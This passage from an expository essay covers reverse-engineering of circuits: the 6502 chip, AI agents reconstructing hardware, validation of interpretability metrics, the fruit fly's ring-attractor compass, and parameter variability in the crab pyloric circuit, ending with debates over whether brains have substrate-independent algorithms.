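This method is better at finding which parts matter, but it doesn't show what they do. It also requires many more tests in larger systems. The 6502 has over six million pairs of transistors, and far more groups of three. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which took the 6502 study as one of its starting points, sets a higher standard. An explanation should summarise how a circuit computes its function, and researchers should test it by changing as little of the circuit as possible, so replacing the whole circuit with another that gives the same outputs wouldn't count.

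### Recovering a chip's structure

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the 6502 to find out which transistors affect which others. They changed one transistor at a time and noted which others behaved differently within half a clock cycle. In one short stretch of activity, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were linked this way. The links also changed over time. One transistor affected many others at one moment but very few at two earlier ones. Even a complete wiring diagram therefore doesn't show which connections matter at a given moment.

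They then trained a transformer to predict these links from recordings of the undisturbed chip running *Donkey Kong*. They used half of the transistors for training and the other half for testing. The transformer averaged 0.48 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing would score roughly 0.01. Correlation, Granger causality and two other standard methods scored at most 0.13. The transformer did about as well on the other two games without further training.

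This shows that recordings contain much more information about causes than the standard methods extract. But the transformer had to learn from a large collection of known links, which would be hard to get for a brain. A list of links is also much less than a description of the processor's registers and instructions.

AI agents have since gone further with other chips. In Zhou, Li and colleagues' *HWRE-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received only the physical layout of a small circuit of about 1,900 logic gates, without the designers' names for its parts. The agent reconstructed the wiring, corrected its own error and simulated the circuit. It identified the main steps of the computation, including finding the largest of several numbers and adding up exponentials. It then wrote a new design that matched the original's outputs in every one of more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles, and the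 whole process took less than ten minutes.

Unlike Jonas and Kording's methods, the agent could test the circuit on inputs it chose, and it presumably knew from training what common circuits look like. Jonas and Kording had said that the most obvious help would come from better theories, because anyone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. Neuroscientists have no comparable catalogue of the brain's circuits.

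Zhou and colleagues caution that matching outputs don't prove understanding, since an exact copy of the wiring would match too. In another test, agents received a specification of what a chip should do and had to write checks that would expose eight faults in it. With one set of instructions, GPT-6.1-sol spent 33% of its actions analysing the circuit and passed in six of nine valid runs. With shorter instructions that called the chip a black box, it spent 2% and passed in three of five. These success rates are too close to tell apart with so few runs, so passing didn't show whether the agent had studied the circuit.

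### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can check their methods in the same way on neural networks whose algorithm they already know. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to build such networks. Researchers can translate a simple program directly into a network's weights, or use interchange interventions during training to push an ordinary network towards a particular algorithm.

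In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used a network of the first kind, the 6502, and other systems, including a gas and a population of predators and prey. The network ranks the numbers in a list by counting, for each number, how many of the others are smaller. For every system, they wrote a correct explanation and several wrong ones, then tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish the correct explanation from the wrong ones.

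Measures that only compare outputs or look for statistical similarities were unreliable. For example, one of the systems was a circuit that adds two-bit numbers. A wrong explanation of this circuit can reverse the carried digit and then correct for this in the next step, so it gives the right answer to every sum but is wrong about the steps in between.

The most reliable measures change parts of the system and check whether the explanation predicts the effects. They also change the parts that the explanation leaves out, because leaving a part out implies that it has no effect. A new measure that does both detected all six errors in a set of deliberately difficult cases. Versions that didn't test the omitted parts missed two. Interchange accuracy, the usual score for matching an algorithm to a network, detected only two. One of its weaknesses is that it checks only the final output.

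About 30 interventions were enough to expose most wrong explanations, but rare errors took more. One wrong explanation of the ranking network failed only when the first number in the list was the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists, so the number of interventions needed to detect it grew in proportion to the length of the list.

Méloux and colleagues compared simulations of the 6502's transistors, logic gates and instructions. Under the new measure, the correct matches passed and versions with one bit of the accumulator stuck at 0 failed. This supports the textbook description of the chip, but the test compared only the values in the registers, so it didn't check the steps inside the arithmetic unit.

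The researchers also supplied every translation between levels by hand. Their measure can only test explanations that have already been proposed, and it doesn't fully exclude the contrived translations that can match almost any algorithm to a network. *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for finding the parts of a network behind its behaviour. Its results support methods that estimate how much each part contributes to the output, but cast doubt on using sparse autoencoders to locate variables that researchers already know to look for.

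## The fly's compass and the crab's stomach rhythm

The fruit fly's sense of direction is a rare case in which neuroscientists knew what mechanism to look for before they studied the circuit. In the 1990s, theorists trying to explain how rats keep track of which way they are facing proposed that the brain might use a ring of neurons. About twenty years later, researchers found a ring in flies that behaves much as the theory predicted. Neuroscientists also know a great deal about the circuit that moves a crab's stomach, but its settings differ greatly from one crab to the next.

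### A ring that holds a direction

A ring attractor is a network in which each neuron stands for a direction. Neurons that stand for similar directions excite one another, and neurons that stand for very different directions inhibit one another. Activity therefore gathers in a single patch, called the bump, and sustains itself after the signal that started it stops. The bump's position represents the animal's heading.

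Theorists generally assumed that this takes a large number of neurons, because in a small ring the bump would settle at one of a few fixed directions. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, proved that even a tiny ring can hold any direction if its connections have exactly the right strengths. One of their solutions, for six neurons spaced 60° apart, is simple enough to check by hand:

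| Angle between two neurons | 0° (a neuron's effect on itself) | 60° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each unit of activity | +2/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

Each neuron also receives a constant input and inhibition from the whole ring, and these cancel when the total activity is 4. A neuron stays silent if its inputs add up to less than zero.

Suppose the neurons for 300°, 0° and 60° have activities of 1, 2 and 1. The middle neuron receives 4/3 from itself and 1/3 from each neighbour, a total of 2. The neuron for 60° receives 2/3 from itself, 2/3 from the middle neuron and −1/3 from the neuron for 300°, a total of 1. Each neuron's input equals its current activity, so the bump stays centred on 0°. Activities of 0.5, 2 and 1.5 also sustain themselves, as do 0, 2 and 2. Those bumps are centred on about 16° and 30°, which fall between the directions that individual neurons represent.

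But the balance is delicate. If all the connections in the table were 1% weaker, the difference between the two outer neurons would shrink by 1% at each step, and the bump would slide back to 0°. If the connections were 1% stronger, the bump would slide to 30°.

### Turning the bump

The bump also has to move when the animal turns. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, worked out how this happens in flies. The compass neurons, which carry the bump, branch around a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. They form loops with a second population, called shift neurons, which is split into left and right halves.

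1. The compass neurons pass a copy of the bump to each half.
2. When the fly turns left, the left half becomes more active and the right half less active.
3. The shift neurons send their activity back to the ring, but slightly to one side of where it came from. The left half sends it further clockwise and the right half further anticlockwise.
4. Because the left half is now stronger, it pulls the bump clockwise, just as the needle of a hand-held compass swings clockwise in its case when the owner turns left.

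When the fly walks straight ahead, the two halves balance and the bump stays where it is. This short procedure adds each turn to the old heading, and it works for any series of turns from any starting direction.

Turner-Evans and colleagues recorded from single shift neurons while flies walked in darkness. Neurons with cell bodies on the right fired faster during right turns and slower during left turns, and those on the left did the opposite. Walking speed had little effect on their firing. When the researchers blocked the output of the shift neurons, the activity of the compass neurons changed, so the compass depends on the loop.

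### Overwriting a fly's heading

Seelig and Jayaraman had discovered the bump in 2015 by imaging the brains of flies walking on a ball in virtual reality (*Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*). The bump followed visual landmarks when there were any, and otherwise followed the fly's own movements. On its own, this kind of evidence can mislead, as the microprocessor example showed.

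A stronger test is to change the bump and see how the network responds. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, made compass neurons sensitive to light and used a laser to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring. As the new bump grew, the old one faded away. After the laser stopped, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly around the ring. A ring attractor predicts this gradual drift, whereas simple competition, with the most active group of neurons winning, should sometimes make the bump vanish and reappear far away.

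The experiments also helped to choose between versions of the theory. In the six-neuron example, excitation fades smoothly into inhibition as the angle grows. Kim and colleagues' results fitted better with a version in which neurons excite only their close neighbours and inhibit all the others equally. Noorman and colleagues found that small rings with other patterns of connection can also hold any direction, so the choice of version matters more for the exact wiring than for the algorithm.

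Creating a bump had little effect on the flies' behavior, which leaves open whether they use it. Jonathan Green and colleagues answered this in 2019 with flies walking steadily in one direction. When the researchers artificially rotated the bump, the flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring it back. The bump therefore meets the usual conditions for a representation. It carries information about the fly's heading, the fly steers by it, and it can be wrong. The fly acts on its heading without an observer, whether or not Searle is right that computing needs one.

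### An uneven ring

Researchers have since traced the wiring with electron microscopes. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* (2020) reports finding the connection patterns that theorists had proposed for holding the bump, turning it and tying it to landmarks. In *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021), Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues mapped all of the roughly 3,000 neurons in the surrounding region and confirmed the resemblance to a ring attractor.

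The real ring is less regular than the theoretical one. According to *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* (Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues, 2024), a fly has fewer than 50 compass neurons in eight groups, 45° apart, yet their activity tracks its heading to within a few degrees. One well-studied fly has 47, so the eight groups can't all be the same size. Much of the inhibition also comes from a separate population of neurons in another structure.

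Biswas and colleagues found that this wiring can form an exact ring attractor if the strengths of its connections are rescaled by cell type, which chemical signals in the brain might do. But they first averaged out the differences between directions, which account for much of the ring's messy appearance. The uneven wiring may also have a regular design underneath. Replacing each neuron in an ideal ring with several clones that together do its job, and dividing its connections unequally among them, makes the wiring look haphazard but leaves the bump's behavior exactly the same. Several flies' wiring diagrams show signs of such clones.

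Some of the unevenness comes from the measurements. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) compared nine wiring diagrams of the compass circuit, some of them from the same fly. Changing the software that detects synapses altered one fly's diagram by about 80% of the smallest difference between two flies' diagrams.

They then trained simulated networks to remember a direction, using the wiring of each of four flies. Nearly all the networks that learned the task formed a ring attractor and were accurate to within 2°. But changing every connection by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°. When the researchers transferred the trained settings to another fly's wiring, the networks did little better than guessing.

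A living fly can hardly keep its synapses constant to within 1%. Either something in the brain keeps retuning them, or the compass is only roughly a ring attractor and relies on landmarks to correct its errors. Yad and Nabila's analysis of recordings from 15 flies fits both explanations. Over 40 seconds, the bump's squared error grew about eight times as much in darkness as with a bright landmark. The simulated networks may also be more fragile than they need to be, because their training rewarded accuracy but not robustness. Networks trained with random disturbances withstood changes better but were less precise.

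Remembering a direction doesn't seem to require the fly's wiring. In Yad and Nabila's pilot study, networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring had errors of only about 1° to 5° after training, although they stored the directions along a distorted loop. The real wiring may matter more for turning. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) simulated the circuit with many plausible values for properties that a wiring diagram doesn't show. The real wiring tracked turns better than either of two rewired versions in just under half of the cases, and worse in less than a tenth. This advantage is modest, so a neat description fits the fly's compass well, but a circuit could do the same job in other ways.

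### A rhythm with many settings

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of a few dozen neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about once a second. Pacemaker neurons fire a burst, which silences two other kinds of neuron, called LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP recovers first and fires, then PY fires, and then the pacemakers start again.

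This description is short, but the rhythm depends on many quantities. Each neuron has several types of channel that let particular ions through its membrane, and the number of open channels of each type affects how soon and how long the neuron fires. The strengths of the synapses also affect the rhythm. A common model of the circuit reduces it to three cells and still has 31 adjustable settings, 24 for channels and seven for synapses.

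Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked in 2004 how precisely these values must be set. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, they combined several versions of each cell with a range of strengths for each synapse, and simulated more than 20 million circuits. Most did not produce a proper pyloric rhythm, but hundreds of thousands did. Some of these produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms with very different settings.

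Real animals vary too. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties that shape the rhythm vary two- to sixfold between animals. Marder suggests that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason to expect this variation. A circuit has far more settings than its output has features, so many combinations of settings must produce the same output.

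Later simulations showed that circuit settings could still vary widely under stricter conditions. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits whose cells all start and stop firing in the same order and with similar timing. Seven of the circuits' 15 settings ranged over more than 94% of the values allowed.

The settings can't vary independently, though, because a change in one often has to make up for a change in another. Suppose a rhythm needs two settings whose product is 12. One crab might have 2 and 6, and another 6 and 2. A researcher who averaged the two crabs' settings would get 4 and 4, whose product is 16, so a crab with the average settings would have no working rhythm. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues demonstrated this problem with model neurons in 2002. Averaging measurements from many animals,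 a standard practice in neuroscience, can therefore produce a description that fits none of them.

Whether all crabs share one design depends on the level of description, much as it did for the networks that add on a clock face. In every crab, the same cells inhibit the same targets and fire in the same order. But the channels that make LP wait before firing may differ from crab to crab. This variation is evidence against a single correct list of settings, but the short description of the rhythm still holds.

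### Crabs in warm water

A crab's body temperature follows the sea's, and heat speeds up some channels more than others, which could disrupt the rhythm's timing. Lamont Tang and colleagues found in 2010 that warming the ganglion from 7°C to 23°C made the rhythm about four times as fast, but most neurons kept firing at the same point in each cycle. They suggested that evolution may restrict how strongly each process responds to heat while allowing the amounts of the channels to vary.

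Marder's group has also tested changes in acidity and potassium. All the animals coped well with large changes, but under conditions extreme enough to disrupt the rhythm, their circuits broke down in different ways. Two crabs that look alike in ordinary water can therefore have differences that appear only under stress.

This complicates the idea that running an algorithm depends on what would happen in other circumstances. If every possible circumstance counts, no two crabs run the same algorithm. It is more sensible to require the match to hold only over the conditions in which the system works, just as two computers can run the same program even if one would overheat sooner.

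### Neurons or populations?

David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two ways to explain thinking in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021). The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains it by the connections among particular neurons, each with its own job. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by how the activity of a whole population of neurons moves through a space of possible patterns. They favour the Hopfieldian view for cognition, and treat the details of the neurons as part of how the brain carries out the computation.

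Explaining the fly's compass takes both Hopfield's approach and Sherrington's. Hopfield's seems to fit how the compass represents direction, since a direction is a position on a ring of possible patterns and no single neuron holds it. Sherrington's explains how the bump turns, because the turning depends on which identified neurons connect to which others and on an offset visible under a microscope.

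Comparisons between species make a better case for populations of neurons. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) compared models of the fruit fly and locust compasses, which have similar layouts but significantly different connections. Zebrafish appear to use a single ring, while flies have separate rings for the compass and for each half of the shift neurons. In mice, individual direction neurons look too disorderly to fit the symmetrical textbook model. In *Symmetries and continuous attractors in disordered neural circuits*, Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2025) investigate how such neurons can still produce orderly activity together. If they are right, someone studying mouse neurons one at a time could easily miss a neat mechanism.

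### Fitting the world directly

Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein expect most of the brain to have no compact mechanism of this kind. In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), they argue that brains and artificial neural networks both work by adjusting a vast number of connections until their responses fit a vast number of examples.

Fitting a curve to points on a graph illustrates the idea. If the points come from a thrown ball, a physicist can describe them with a formula that has three adjustable numbers, and use it to predict where the ball will go next. Someone who doesn't know the formula can draw a very flexible curve that passes close to every point. This works for new points that lie among the old ones, but it is almost useless for predicting what happens beyond them. Hasson and colleagues think that a brain with enough experience rarely has to predict anything outside the range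 of that experience. Evolution and learning select whatever works, whether or not scientists could understand it.

The crabs support part of this. Their circuits settle on any settings that are good enough, not on a standard solution. But the ganglion has only a few dozen neurons, so we can't tell from it what happens with billions of connections, and its rhythm isn't a response to a huge set of examples.

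A more serious problem is that blind fitting sometimes finds a compact mechanism. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock was trained only on examples, and it ended up using trigonometry. Evolution, which is also blind, produced the fly's compass. Heading has a simple structure, since every direction is related to its neighbours in the same way. A mechanism that shares this structure can handle turns the fly has never made. Direct fit is therefore more plausible for tasks without such a structure, such as recognising faces. Hasson and colleagues themselves leave open how people come to reason beyond their experience.

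### Lifting a program out of a brain

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru go further and deny that a brain has a program separate from its material, concluding that in brains "the substrate is the algorithm". They set out this view, which they call biological computationalism, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025). Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* explains that they contrast the brain with a conventional computer, which keeps its memory, processor and software apart, so the same software can run on another machine. In a brain, voltages, flows of ions and spreading chemicals do the computing, and the need to save energy has shaped how they do it.

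They are mainly concerned with consciousness. Research in Estonia (2026) infers that larger digital models may not be enough to create a synthetic mind, and that engineers may need new kinds of physical machine. According to SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness*, the question for these engineers is what kind of physical system would make an algorithm inseparable from the system's own dynamics.

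The crab's ganglion fits the first half of this view. It contains no stored instructions, and the same channels both register the rhythm's current stage and advance it. But a system without stored instructions can still have an organisation that works in another material. In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to neurons from a lobster's pyloric circuit whose rhythm had broken down. The combined circuit recovered its characteristic rhythm, so at least for producing this rhythm, lobster neurons can work with a component that has no ion channels.

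Functionalists can build on such cases. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) repeats the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why the material should matter for consciousness when it doesn't for so many other things the body does, such as controlling movement. The burden of proof does belong to those who think the material matters, but the question doesn't refute them. Everyone can agree that an artificial rhythm works because it moves the same muscles as a natural one, but there is no equally simple test for consciousness.

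Biological computationalism is more convincing as a claim about how hard the copying would be. In Yad and Nabila's simulations, all four flies' wiring supported the same algorithm, but the settings that made it work in one fly were useless in another. Even after the researchers readjusted about thirty settings, one for each type of neuron, networks moved between flies were still wrong by 57° on average. People could run the ring algorithm on any computer, but to copy one fly's compass they would have to reproduce far more of its physical detail. Nobody knows how much physical detail a copy of a person's mind would need.

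### From small circuits to thinking

We can probably learn little about thinking from the pyloric rhythm, because it drives muscles and nothing in it seems to represent anything. It is still relevant to the biology of thinking brains, since human neurons also depend on many types of ion channel that can compensate for one another.

The compass is closer, because the fly keeps a record of something it can't currently see and uses it to decide where to go. Flies also calculate with such records. A fly blown sideways by the wind travels in a different direction from the one it faces. Cheng Lyu and colleagues showed in 2022 that the fly's brain works out the direction of travel by adding vectors. A bump can represent a vector if its position gives the direction and its height gives the length, so adding bumps adds the vectors.

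But researchers could find these mechanisms partly because they already knew exact mathematical solutions to the problems. A direction can be described with one number and a velocity with two. The thought that John loves Mary, by contrast, has parts with different roles, and nobody has yet traced such a thought through the individual neurons of any brain.
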